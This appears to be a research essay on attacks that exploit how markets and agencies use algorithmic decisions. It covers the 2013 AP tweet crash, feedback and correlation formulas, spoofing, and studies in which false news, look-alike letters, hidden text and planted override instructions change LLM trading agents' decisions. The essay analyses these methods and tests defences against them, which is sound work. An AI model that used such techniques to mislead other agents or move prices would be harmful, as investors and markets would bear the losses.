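# Attacks on the economic, governmental and infrastructure systems that depend on AI decisions

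## How an attack can target a system and leave its algorithm intact

A system-level attack is an attempt to change the outcome of a larger system, such as a market, a road network or a public agency, by exploiting how that system uses an algorithm's decisions. The algorithm itself may work as its designers intended. In a standard example, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and at 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013 falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injured president. *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (ABC News, 2013) reports that AP staff disclosed the break-in within ten minutes and that Twitter suspended the account after fifteen, by which time users had retweeted the post about 4,000 times. Meanwhile, US share prices fell by about 1 per cent, briefly erasing some $136 billion in market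 value, and then recovered. Trading programs that scan news and social media appear to have sold because of the post, and other programs appear to have sold because prices were falling.

Nobody has shown that the hackers tampered with the trading programs. If bombs really had gone off at the White House, selling shares within seconds would have been profitable. Tero Karppi, a media scholar at the University at Buffalo, says in R&D World's *With One False Tweet, Computer-based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (2015) that the episode is often cited as a system failure, but that he regards it as a case of algorithms working as designed.

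It is harder to determine how much of the fall the programs caused. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015), a computer-security paper, states as fact that trading bots treated the post as bad news within seconds. In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Karppi and Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research think causal claims about the link are difficult to make, because the event was so fast and trading firms keep their algorithms so secret. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) infers from the size of the drop that one post cannot explain it, and that traders' reactions to one another must have contributed.

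### Doctored inputs, tampered training data and true-looking lies

Most research on attacking AI concerns the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a standard vocabulary for the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input to a model already in use, so that the input still resembles the original but the model's prediction changes to one the attacker wants. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or modifies training examples, or changes the model's parameters, and the model learns the wrong thing. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nearly the same distinction between "input attacks" and "poisoning attacks". Its running example of an input attack is a few pieces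 of tape on a stop sign, which lead a self-driving car's vision system to report a green light.

One way to tell an attack on the algorithm from an attack on the system is to ask whether the algorithm's output would have been right if the signal had been true. A taped stop sign is still a stop sign, so a model that misreads it is wrong. A program that sold shares on the AP headline had read it correctly, and selling would have made sense if there had been explosions at the White House, but the report was false. Better models can help with taped signs, but they don't protect against hijacked news accounts, because a program that read the headline more accurately would still have sold.

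Comiter defines an AI attack as manipulation meant to make an AI system malfunction, a definition that excludes the AP episode. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to ordinary cybersecurity, which covers the theft of a Twitter account but does little to explain why the theft moved a stock market.

The categories overlap, though, as Comiter's own historical analogy shows. Before D-Day the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Pas de Calais. German analysts took the balloons in the aerial photographs for real tanks, and the German command left Normandy under-fortified. Comiter tells the story to explain input attacks, and the deception was an input attack on the analysts, who misread the pictures. It was also a system-level attack on the army that relied on them, because the Allies mainly wanted to influence where the German divisions were stationed. A system-level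 attack can therefore use doctored inputs, and it can also use ordinary lies.

*Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, predicted that most attacks on machine-learning systems would leave the learning part alone, because the software around it is easier to break. Stickers can make a model read a stop sign as a speed limit, but an intruder could simply swap the two labels in the database. *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), his essay for the Belfer Center, extends the idea of hacking from computers to any system of rules, including tax codes, financial markets and elections. Schneier defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules while subverting their intent, and he argues that computers change the speed, scale and scope of hacking. He worries most about an AI that finds loopholes by itself, whereas in a system-level attack people (or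 their software) exploit a loophole that an algorithm's routine behaviour opens up. His hackers also follow the rules, while many system-level attackers commit fraud at the point where the signal enters. His work still applies to system-level attacks because it shows that a system can work against its purpose while each of its parts runs to specification.

Later classifications do not quite cover system-level attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A system-level attack is malicious and does systemic damage, but it needs no malfunction, and the algorithm involved is often a narrow trading rule or route planner rather than general-purpose AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind have come closer with a list of "systemic traps" for populations of AI agents, which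 are programs built on language models that act for a person or firm.

### The feedback loop

System-level attacks work through a four-step loop. The world produces signals, which are any inputs that an algorithm treats as evidence about the world, such as a headline, an order, a phone's location, a click or a complaint. An algorithm turns the signals into a decision. People and other algorithms respond to the decision. Their responses change the world, which produces new signals.

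In April 2013, a false post about the White House from the AP's hacked Twitter account set off automated selling. *The AP Twitter hack*, in The Week, cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting and blames the market's nosedive on software that monitors headlines. The sales lowered prices, and programs that sell into falling markets can react to a lower price without processing the news behind it. The attacker acted only once, and the rest was a cascade, a chain in which one automated action triggers the next without further input from the attacker.

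Inspecting each algorithm on its own can miss the danger. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term "emergent behaviour" for system behaviour that arises from the interaction of components and cannot be deduced from how the components behave individually. For example, a rule that sells on bad news is sensible, and so is a rule that sells when prices drop quickly. If both operate in the same market, a false report can make the first rule sell, and the resulting price drop can make the second sell too.

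True signals also pass through the loop. After the White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine and AP disowned the post, prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen, but the recovery did not compensate anyone who had sold at the bottom.

Four features make a system more exposed to this sort of attack.

The system accepts signals that it does not verify. AP had millions of followers and a name people trusted, and a program reading its account could not independently check, in the first seconds, who was posting. Signals that are free to forge are the worst case, because an attacker can make as many as the system will accept.

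The system acts automatically. A person reviewing its decisions before they take effect would be slow and make mistakes, but might check a report, for example by telephoning the White House. Karppi expects "unpredictable consequences" wherever computers analyse what is spreading on Twitter and make decisions based on it faster than people can respond.

Many algorithms in a system share inputs. If a thousand firms read the same feed, one false item reaches them all, so the presence of other firms does little to protect any one of them.

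And feedback is fast, so that the response to one decision returns as a new signal before anyone can check the old one.

### Two amplifiers

The loop gain, G, is the share of a disturbance that the loop adds again on each round. Suppose a false headline pushes a price down by an amount a. Programs that follow the price sell, which pushes it down by a further G × a. They respond to that fall too, adding G × G × a, and so on. The total is a + Ga + G²a + …, and for any G between 0 and 1 it settles at

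a / (1 − G).

The disturbance doubles when G = 0.5 and grows tenfold when G = 0.9. In the second case, a headline that would lower the price by 0.1 per cent on its own lowers it by 1 per cent. When G is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the movement continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as an exchange halting trading or the sellers running out of shares.

The final disturbance rises steeply as G approaches 1, so a small reduction in G helps far more when G is high. Cutting G from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final disturbance, from ten times a to five times, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the disturbance only from two times a to about 1.7. At G = 0.9 the loop takes 22 rounds to deliver nine tenths of its total effect. People therefore have about three weeks to notice before most of the damage is done if a round lasts a day, but less than half a minute if it lasts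 a second. Some responses reduce the disturbance. Bargain hunters who buy when prices drop give the loop a negative gain, and at G = −0.5 only two thirds of the original disturbance remains.

The formula assumes that G stays the same from round to round, which is probably not true in a real market, since frightened traders react more strongly than calm ones. Outsiders also can't easily estimate G for an episode like that of April 2013, because the firms involved keep their algorithms private. The formula is more useful for identifying fragile systems than for predicting how far a particular price will fall.

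The other amplifier is correlated response: many algorithms acting the same way at the same time because they share inputs, models or rules. Take N algorithms, each with actions that vary by a standard deviation s (the usual measure of spread), and let r be the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for independent to 1 for lockstep. The variance of their average action is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s². Tidying up and taking the square root gives the spread of the average:

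s × √(r + (1 − r)/N).

| Correlation r | 10 algorithms | 1,000 algorithms | 1,000,000 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32s | 0.03s | 0.001s |
| 0.01 | 0.33s | 0.10s | 0.10s |
| 0.1 | 0.44s | 0.32s | 0.32s |
| 0.5 | 0.74s | 0.71s | 0.71s |

The swings of a thousand independent algorithms largely cancel out. If the algorithms have a correlation of r = 0.5, their average swings about 22 times as widely. Even r = 0.01, which would be hard to spot in any pair of algorithms, more than triples the spread of the average. Adding more algorithms helps little past a certain point, because the spread of the average never falls below s × √r, where s is the spread of a single algorithm.

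An attacker can exploit the source of the correlation between algorithms. Each algorithm's action depends partly on what they all share and partly on its own data and quirks. The individual parts average out, but the common part does not. Falsifying a news feed that all the algorithms read therefore shifts the common part of every algorithm's action in a direction the attacker chooses, whereas falsifying one firm's private data affects only one algorithm in a thousand.

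The amplifiers' effects also multiply. If the average action is the disturbance that enters the loop, a thousand algorithms with r = 0.5 and G = 0.9 produce a typical swing of about 7s, over two hundred times the 0.03s they produce with r = 0 and no feedback.

### What goes wrong, and for whose benefit

Distortion is the gap between the outcome a system reaches under attack and the one it would have reached on true signals. In markets, it produces wrong prices. Besides the AP case, *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015) describes how social bots and spam accounts are used to talk up a stock. In transport and energy, distortion directs cars or electricity away from the real demand. Rankings can produce false winners, such as a product that rises because its seller has bought popularity. Where an algorithm enforces rules, false complaints can make it lock innocent people out of an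 account or a service. In politics, distortion produces false public support, which *Manipulation and abuse on social media* discusses as astroturf, or fake grassroots.

An attacker can also do damage more slowly, by making operators lose trust in a system. Comiter imagines an attacker who makes a video alarm treat stray cats and blowing trees as intruders until the operator, sick of false alarms, switches it off, which lets a real intruder get in. The attacker makes the model err, but the damage comes from the operator's reasonable reaction to the errors, and it lasts after the attacker has stopped.

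Some of these gaps are much easier to measure than others. In April 2013, prices before the post and after the correction showed roughly where the market would have stood without the post. Rankings and public consultations offer no such comparison. Nobody sees the list that honest clicks would have produced, so the distortion may be large but hard to detect.

Attackers who target the system may want profit, disruption, or a particular decision from whoever relies on the algorithm. Comiter says attacks on models aim to cause damage, hide something, or degrade faith in the system. Hiding is rarely the aim when the target is the system. Someone who fakes news for trading programs wants them to notice it and act, whereas someone smuggling propaganda past a content filter wants the algorithm to miss it.

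### Gaming, protest and accident

The definition requires intent, and it is unclear whether the AP case meets it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* attributes the post to a member of a hacking group that supported the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad. The charges it lists include a hoax about a terrorist attack and, for a separate scheme, extortion, but none concerns share prices. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* had already left open whether anyone meant to destabilise the market. If the hijackers wanted only alarm and publicity, the crash was a by-product, and strictly speaking the episode was a hoax that happened to show how a system-level attack would work.

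An accident can look the same as an attack from inside the loop. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost around $460 million in 45 minutes because of an error in its own trading algorithm, with no attacker involved. The formula for loop gain applies to a disturbance whatever its origin, so defences that lower G work against accidents as well as deception.

Ordinary gaming differs from an attack mainly in that its signal is true, as when a shop climbs a ranking by improving its goods instead of buying reviews. Much conduct falls in between. For example, a shop that asks only its happiest customers for reviews gets statements that are each honest but misleading as a group. Schneier's examples of hacking, from frequent-flier schemes to corporate tax avoidance, mostly fall in between too, because people exploit the rules without lying.

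Protest is harder to classify. Comiter allows that people living under autocratic surveillance may attack AI systems to protect themselves, much as they use tools that disguise their internet traffic. If a thousand people each file a genuine complaint on the same afternoon, an enforcement system that only counts complaints cannot distinguish them from one person with a thousand accounts. Security researchers call the use of fake identities to pose as many independent users, devices or agents a Sybil attack. The protesters have coordinated, but they have not deceived anyone about how many they are, and that seems the right place to draw the line.

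### Grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about system-level attacks falls into four grades. A documented attack is carried out on a real system for the attacker's own ends and confirmed by an operator, a court or investigators. A demonstration on a live system uses the same methods to show that they work. In one example, which Schneier recounts in his Belfer Center essay, researchers slipped machine-written comments into a US government consultation and then asked officials to remove them. In a simulation or laboratory test, researchers build the system themselves. Theory covers arguments, formulas and scenarios, including the two formulas above and the smart-grid and welfare scenarios of Darius and colleagues. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) warns that the combination of rumour-spreading bots and trading systems that read social media is "ripe with risks". This general warning is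 also theory, although the events behind it, such as the AP crash, were real.

The grades of evidence do not form a simple ranking from strong to weak. A documented attack proves that someone carried it out, but it happens only once, amid many other influences, so its effect is hard to isolate. A simulation can run the same day with and without the false signal and measure the distortion exactly, but only for a system simple enough to simulate. It also helps to grade each claim about an attack separately. In the April 2013 case, the hijacking and the fall in prices are both on record, the role of trading algorithms is a well-supported inference, and the intention to move the market is a guess.

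## False news fed to automated traders

Anyone can post a false claim, but the attacker usually controls only the post. The claim changes a share price only if a news feed carries it, a program reads it and acts on it, and the resulting orders are large enough.

Fortune (2013) reported in the week of the AP hack that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters already sold news feeds that trading programs could read. The feeds tagged individual words and ranked each as good or bad, and a trading firm's computer added up the rankings. A sentence containing "bombing", "White House" and "injured" would presumably have scored very badly. Streambase, a supplier to high-speed trading firms, had let its clients put tweets into their trading programs since 2009.

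Language models can do the same job with more attention to context. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built a typical system in which a model matches each headline to a company and scores it from −1 (bad news) to 1 (good news). The system combines that score with a forecast based on past prices to decide whether to buy, hold or sell. An AI agent reads the news and market data together and chooses the trade itself. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, note that customers of the US broker Robinhood can now let outside AI agents trade for them, and that two other brokers have followed.

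Traders can profit by reading headlines quickly. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*, a 2026 paper on small-company shares, cites work by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that GPT-4's scores of headlines predicted both the market's first reaction and the drift that followed. The effect was stronger for smaller companies and for bad news. Smaller companies are also easier to target with false news, because it takes fewer orders to move their shares.

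In the last step, the trades mechanically move the price. An order to buy immediately takes the cheapest shares on offer, and a large order uses them up, so the next trade happens at a higher price.

### Fifteen seconds in April 2013

The AP post went out at 1:07:50 p.m. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-research firm Nanex, told Fortune that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds later. That is slow for programs that respond in milliseconds, and most of them responded only to specific events, such as the monthly jobs figures. Hunsader therefore thinks people made the first trades and programs built to follow the market then sold too. Some of those programs may already have processed the bad news and so sold faster than usual. By his count, a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds.

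Other accounts give different times and sums. A trader's blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, says the sell-off began about two minutes after the tweet and the market fully recovered within six. WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* puts the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $121 billion rather than $136 billion, and adds that the oil price and US bond yields also fell. Both sums measure the drop in the total value of the index's shares at the lowest point. Hunsader expected the losses of those who sold to be small and widely spread, with slow-moving mutual funds among the losers.

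If Hunsader is right, better checking of news would have stopped only some of the selling, because the programs that followed prices were reacting to a real fall.

### The Pentagon picture and the tariff pause

On 22 May 2023 a picture of black smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by accounts with paid verification badges, one of which posed as a Bloomberg news feed. There had been no explosion, and the picture appeared to be AI-generated. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes, around the time local firefighters denied the story. As far as is publicly known, nobody has established who made the picture, whether they wanted to move the market, or whether people or programs did the selling.

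The tariff headline of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. That morning, with markets falling over President Trump's new tariffs, posts on X claimed that his adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had told a television interviewer only that the president would decide. The news channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had opened sharply lower, jumped to a gain of more than 3 per cent. The rise added over $2 trillion in market value, most of which was lost when the White House called the story fake news. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause that left out China.

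This looks more like a misquotation that spread than a plot, and nobody has publicly established intent. The speed of the jump suggests automated trading, but nobody has shown how much of the buying came from programs. CNBC later said it had aired unconfirmed information while covering the market's moves, so the price rise that the claim helped cause also helped get the claim onto television.

Neither episode is a documented attack. Intent is clearer in an older case that Rizvani and colleagues cite, the Emulex hoax of August 2000. A former employee of a press-release service bet against the shares of Emulex, a maker of networking hardware, and then issued a false announcement about the company. The shares lost more than half their value before trading stopped, and he pleaded guilty to fraud.

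### One false report, fifteen stocks

Wang and Saxena tested how easily a false report changes the decisions of an AI trading agent. Their agent is about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It receives prices, technical indicators, news and its current position, and returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares. It has instructions to follow the trend. The attacker can only post in public, and doesn't know the agent's instructions or which model it uses.

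The researchers ran about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, using historical data and simulated trades. An attack succeeded if the agent's action or number of shares differed from its choice on the same data without the false item. To check that the model's choices did not vary at random, they repeated the decision without the false item 150 times, and it never changed.

Fabricated news changed 62 per cent of decisions. Planted instructions, which tell the model to ignore its rules or obey a new authority, changed only 14 per cent. A quarter of the planted instructions tried to misuse tools that the agent did not have, but excluding them raises the figure only to 16 per cent. The agent's job is to trade on news, so a false report fits its instructions, while an order to disregard them does not. The false report is therefore a system-level attack, like the AP post.

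Concrete false facts about a company succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for vague negative claims. Two reports of about 30 words, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Adding up to 240 headlines of general market commentary to the feed did not weaken the attack, but Wang and Saxena have not yet tested a feed in which genuine reports contradict the false one.

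For defenders, the most important result is that the success of the false report about the chief executive's arrest depended on its wording. Removing either its source (such as "federal investigators") or its urgent language cut its success from 100 per cent to zero, although it still claimed that the arrest had happened. Calling the report unconfirmed cut success by 60 to 80 per cent. The paper's abstract presents the fall to zero as a general finding about false facts, but it comes from one report about one stock, with five runs for each wording. The tests give good evidence that the agent responds to signs of credibility but don't reliably show how much each sign affects it.

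The attacks' success also depended on the agent's situation. A fake panel of technical indicators succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the agent would otherwise have held, and 12 per cent when it was about to buy. The average success rate ranged from 34 per cent for Microsoft to 87 per cent for Amazon, and roughly halved when the agent was instructed to trade conservatively. The agent also checked which company a report was about, and a lie naming one company changed its decision about another only 7 per cent of the time.

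False good news generally worked better than false bad news. A false report that earnings had beaten expectations succeeded 71 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for one that they had fallen short. An agent that owns no shares can respond to good news by buying, but bad news often leaves it doing nothing, as it would have done anyway. The test recorded no successes against agents that already owned the stock, because they were going to sell it anyway.

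### Larger models and other makers

A larger model, GPT-4o, ignored the fake indicator panels and the fake agreement between several sources, probably because both conflicted with the market data it was given. False facts still succeeded 93 per cent of the time. The market data could not contradict a false report of an overnight arrest, for example.

The five strongest attacks worked about as well on GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, as on GPT-4o, succeeding 45 and 44 per cent of the time. GPT-5 ignored the arrest report on the two stocks where it had no position. On three others, where it was already betting on a rise, the false facts reversed its decision in 33 to 100 per cent of runs. The fake panels, which had not affected GPT-4o, also misled it. The study does not cover the stronger models OpenAI has released since.

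In most of these experiments, the false item was in a block marked as adversarial. Wang and Saxena also tested four models with the item placed unmarked at the top of the news feed, as a real post might appear.

| Model | Maker | Decisions changed, item marked | Decisions changed, item unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 67% | 72% |
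| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 46% |

A buyer who tested Claude only with marked items would have thought it immune. The figures for unmarked items may be somewhat high for news in general, because the researchers used only the 12 false reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini and tested them on three stocks.

### What many agents could do to one stock

The per-agent results say little about markets until someone multiplies them. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of trading in six stocks with an account holding $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. Each false item of good news led the agent to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of shares. If N agents read the same post and react alike, the forced buying comes to

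N × $16,000.

They do not give a value for N because they know of no published estimate of the number of automated readers, and developers keep profitable agents private. The effect also depends on how heavily the stock trades. The table uses three round figures for a day's trading, roughly those of a small company, a large one and one of the most traded in the world.

| Agents (N) | Forced buying | Share of a $20 million day | Share of a $1 billion day | Share of a $10 billion day |
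|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.6 million | 8% | 0.16% | 0.016% |
| 1,000 | $16 million | 80% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | $160 million | 800% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | $1.6 billion | 8,000% | 160% | 16% |

A thousand agents could swamp trading in the small company's stock, but their orders would be a tiny share of a full day's trading in the largest company's. The orders would arrive in less than a day, though. US exchanges are open for 390 minutes, so a stock that trades $10 billion a day trades about $26 million in an average minute. Ten thousand agents acting within the same minute would buy about six times that amount.

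The formula gives an upper estimate because it assumes that every agent sees the post, acts on it, and does not already have its money in another stock. At the average success rate of 62 per cent, the $160 million becomes about $99 million. The formula also assumes accounts of $20,000, and larger accounts would raise the total. Even an accurate figure for the volume of forced orders would not show how far the price would move, because other traders may be willing to sell as it rises. The study's replay leaves out the effect of the agents' own orders on prices.

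The $16,000 figure from the replay is for false good news, and false bad news would probably have a somewhat weaker effect. In the earnings reports, bad news changed decisions less often. When it did change one, the agent usually sold as the attacker intended, but in 60 of the 543 successful attacks that imitated specific events, the agent only cancelled a planned purchase.

It is also unclear who would profit. A single false item changed the simulated account by $30 on average when the news was good and $125 when it was bad, which is little more than noise. A sustained campaign of good news left victims $1,309 richer on average than they would have been without it, because the market was rising. An attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents to gain anything. Wang and Saxena estimate that this would earn about $10 per agent, or $10,000 for a thousand agents, before any extra effect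 from orders that arrive together. It would also require capital and a brokerage account, which the attacker they model does not have.

The risk to whole markets is still theoretical. The studies in this section tested single agents in simulations or on historical data, and none documents a market-wide move caused by AI agents. Wang and Saxena's main example of a real crash set off by text is still the 2013 AP post.

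### Invisible edits, invented crises and nudged news

Three other studies attacked trading systems through the information those systems read. Their findings differ on how much damage to expect, partly because the attackers had different powers.

| Study | What the attacker can do | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Post a visible false item | 15 US stocks, about 10,000 decisions | 62% of decisions changed |
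| Rizvani and colleagues | Alter headlines invisibly on one day | 14-month simulation | Annual return down by up to 17.7 points |
| *TradeTrap* | Replace news and social posts | About 100 US stocks, one month | Return of 5.3%, against 11.6% with real news |
| *AutoRedTrader* | Add altered news daily and adjust the agent's prompt | Bitcoin, 60 trading days | 27% of decisions changed |

Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines in ways a human reader would not notice. In one attack, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so the trading system could not match the headline to a stock and missed the news. This fooled FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, 99 per cent of the time. In the other attack, hidden text reversed the headline's meaning for the model, which worked 67 per cent of the time. One day of altered headlines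 in 14 months reduced the system's total return by about 3.5 per cent on average, and the worst case reduced its annual return by 17.7 percentage points. The system still made a profit, so its owners might never have noticed the attack.

These edits are more like tape on a stop sign than like the AP post, so better text handling should help, for instance by converting look-alike letters to standard ones and discarding text that readers cannot see.

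Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, gave each agent $5,000 and market data from one October. An agent that chose its own tools and actions returned 7.8 per cent without news and 11.6 per cent with real news. The return fell to 5.3 per cent when the researchers replaced the real news with invented crises and breakthroughs. The agent put up to 77 per cent of its money into a single stock when it read the false news and up to 80 per cent when it read real news, so the concentration came from reading news at all, whether true or false.

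Yan and colleagues conclude that a second type of agent, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, partly absorbs the effect of false news. It returned 5.8 per cent under attack, which they describe as close to its return without an attack. But their false-news results include no attack-free run of that agent, and it returned about 1 per cent without an attack in their other experiments, so the comparison cannot show whether the fixed steps protected it. The worst loss came from an attack that requires breaking into the system, whereas posting false news requires only an account. The attacker made this agent act as if it still held shares it had sold, so it kept selling, built up a huge bet against a rising market and lost 61 per cent.

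In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from real news about Bitcoin and changed a number, a cause or the tone, keeping only versions that stayed close to the original and were hard to detect. The attack learned from each round which changes had worked. It altered 16 of 60 daily decisions, compared with 13 for the best of three general-purpose attack methods. The method that showed the agent the most false items altered only nine, so exposure alone did not determine how many decisions changed.

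The *AutoRedTrader* attacker can also edit the agent's prompt, for example to make the agent overconfident, which someone who can only post on social media cannot do. Without prompt editing, the attack still changed 14 decisions, but the agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.5 to 22.3 per cent. The rival methods changed fewer decisions and happened to raise the return, in one case to 52.7 per cent. As in the replay by Wang and Saxena, changing a trader's decisions did not reliably cost it money.

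### Why a text filter cannot spot a good lie

A filter that sees only the text of a post cannot distinguish a true report of a chief executive's arrest from a false one with identical wording. If it blocks 90 per cent of such lies, it will also block about 90 per cent of the true reports they imitate. Wang and Saxena make this argument, and their wording experiment supports it, since the named source and urgent tone that made the lie work are also found in real breaking news. A filter can still catch clumsy lies and planted instructions. The argument applies to filters that examine one item at a time, without market data or another source to compare it with.

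Adding more agents made the trader less susceptible to false news in some arrangements. Wang and Saxena gave the same false items about eight stocks to a trader working alone and to three teams that each ended in the same trader. The trader alone changed its decision 75 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 9 per cent when three analysts reported separately to an aggregator, which passed a summary to the trader, and to 28 per cent in a chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader. It was 74 per cent when three analysts debated for two rounds and the trader read the whole debate.

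In every run of every team, the false claim reached an intermediate agent's output. The aggregator compared it with the other analysts' views and the indicators, then gave the trader a hedged summary, which the trader did not act on. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus, although all three had read the same feed.

It is less clear whether the aggregator can tell false news from true news. When Wang and Saxena tested feeds without false items, the team with the aggregator made the same decision as the single agent on all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade. They did not test it on a genuine report of a sudden arrest. By their own argument, the text of such a report would look the same as the lie, and the indicators have not yet moved when a true story breaks. The aggregator may just make the trader slow to believe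 any dramatic headline. That could be worthwhile for an ordinary investor, but it removes much of the reason for having a machine read the news.

Checking news against recent prices has a similar weakness. If other programs have already traded on false news, the price will appear to confirm it. Liu and colleagues did cut the number of altered decisions from 16 to 11 by giving their agent a summary of past price patterns.

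An agent could address the gap more directly by acting only on claims that carry proof of origin, such as a company's official filing with the US markets regulator. Requiring a signature from a key held outside Twitter would have exposed the 2013 post, because the hijackers controlled AP's account but not its key. It would not have stopped the tariff headline, which real news organisations published in good faith. As Wang and Saxena point out, a signature proves who made a claim but not whether the claim is true.

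Corroboration also protects against honest mistakes, provided that the sources are independent. An agent that counted outlets on 7 April 2025 would have found both CNBC and Reuters carrying the story, but Reuters was relying on CNBC. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* partly addresses this by merging related coverage into one summary before scoring it, so repetition does not give a story more weight. A single convincing lie would still get full weight. In an earlier review of 15 academic trading schemes, Wang and Saxena found none that both verified where a news item came from and checked it against other outlets. Waiting for confirmation is also expensive, since much of the profit from news goes to whoever trades first.

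A limit on trade size does not depend on judging whether a news item is true. If an agent can commit no more than 10 per cent of an account's buying power on a single unconfirmed item, the forced purchase in the $20,000 account falls from $16,000 to $2,000, and ten thousand agents place $20 million of orders instead of $160 million. Wang and Saxena expect traders to adopt such limits early but have not tested one. The limit would not restrain programs that read only prices. Once prices start to move, stopping those programs requires other safeguards, such as the trading halts that exchanges impose.

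## Trading that misleads other traders' algorithms

Many trading programs use only market data, not news, so a trader can mislead them just by placing orders. They follow the order book most closely, which is the exchange's running list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. Each offer, called a limit order, states a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept. Offers to buy are called bids, and offers to sell are called asks. A trade happens when a new order meets the price of a waiting one. Until then, the trader who placed the waiting order can cancel it.

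The book gives a clue to where the price will go next. When there are far more shares for sale than buyers want, the bids tend to run out first and the price falls. Programs often sum this up as the order-book imbalance:

imbalance = (bids − asks) / (bids + asks).

The result lies between −1 (only sellers) and 1 (only buyers). With 500 shares on each side, it is 0. If somebody then offers another 1,500 shares for sale, the book has bids for 500 shares and offers of 2,000, and the imbalance drops to −1,500/2,500, or −0.6. A program that uses the imbalance to forecast prices now predicts a fall, so it sells or lowers its own bids.

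If the person offering the 1,500 shares never meant to sell them, this is spoofing. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) quote the definition in the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010: "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places a small genuine bid alongside the fake asks, waits for the asks to scare other traders into selling at the bid price, and then cancels the asks.

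Spoofing is a system-level attack because the exchange reports the order book accurately and the trading programs read it correctly. The only deception is that the trader does not intend the orders to be filled, which the order book does not show.

The same fake order has less effect in a busier market. Where 5,000 genuine shares wait on each side, 1,500 fake asks move the imbalance only to −0.13, and reaching −0.6 takes 15,000. A larger fake order also exposes the spoofer to a larger loss if other traders accept it. In simulations, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing substantially less profitable, and less harmful to other traders, in markets with many waiting orders than in markets with few.

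### A simulated market with one spoofer

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) built a simulated market that they could run with and without fake orders to measure the distortion from spoofing. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) extended it in a longer paper with the same main title.

The market has one asset, whose true value drifts but tends to return to a long-run average. Either 28 or 65 traders arrive at random, each with an imprecise estimate of the true value and private reasons for wanting more or less of the asset. Some ignore the order book and price their orders from their own estimate. Others use the book to see which recent orders led to trades, estimate the chance of a trade at each price, and choose the price with the highest expected gain.

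A tenth of the way through the trading period, the spoofer places an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid. The genuine orders on each side average 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one, so the fake order would lift the imbalance from 0 to about 0.9 in the smaller market and 0.8 in the larger. Whenever the best bid moves, the spoofer cancels and replaces the fake order. In the model, the spoofer reacts instantly and everyone else is limited to one unit at a time, so nobody can ever accept the fake order and the spoofer runs less risk than a real one would.

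Before adding the spoofer, the researchers searched for combinations of strategies from which no trader would gain by switching. At least some traders learned from the order book in 16 of the 18 settings. Their presence generally brought prices closer to the true value and raised the traders' combined gains.

The spoofer then pushed prices up. In the smaller markets, the learners lost 184 on average, in the model's units of money, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19. In the larger markets, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net loss was less than 1 per cent of the largest possible gain from trade, which was about 18,400 in the smaller markets and 43,500 in the larger.

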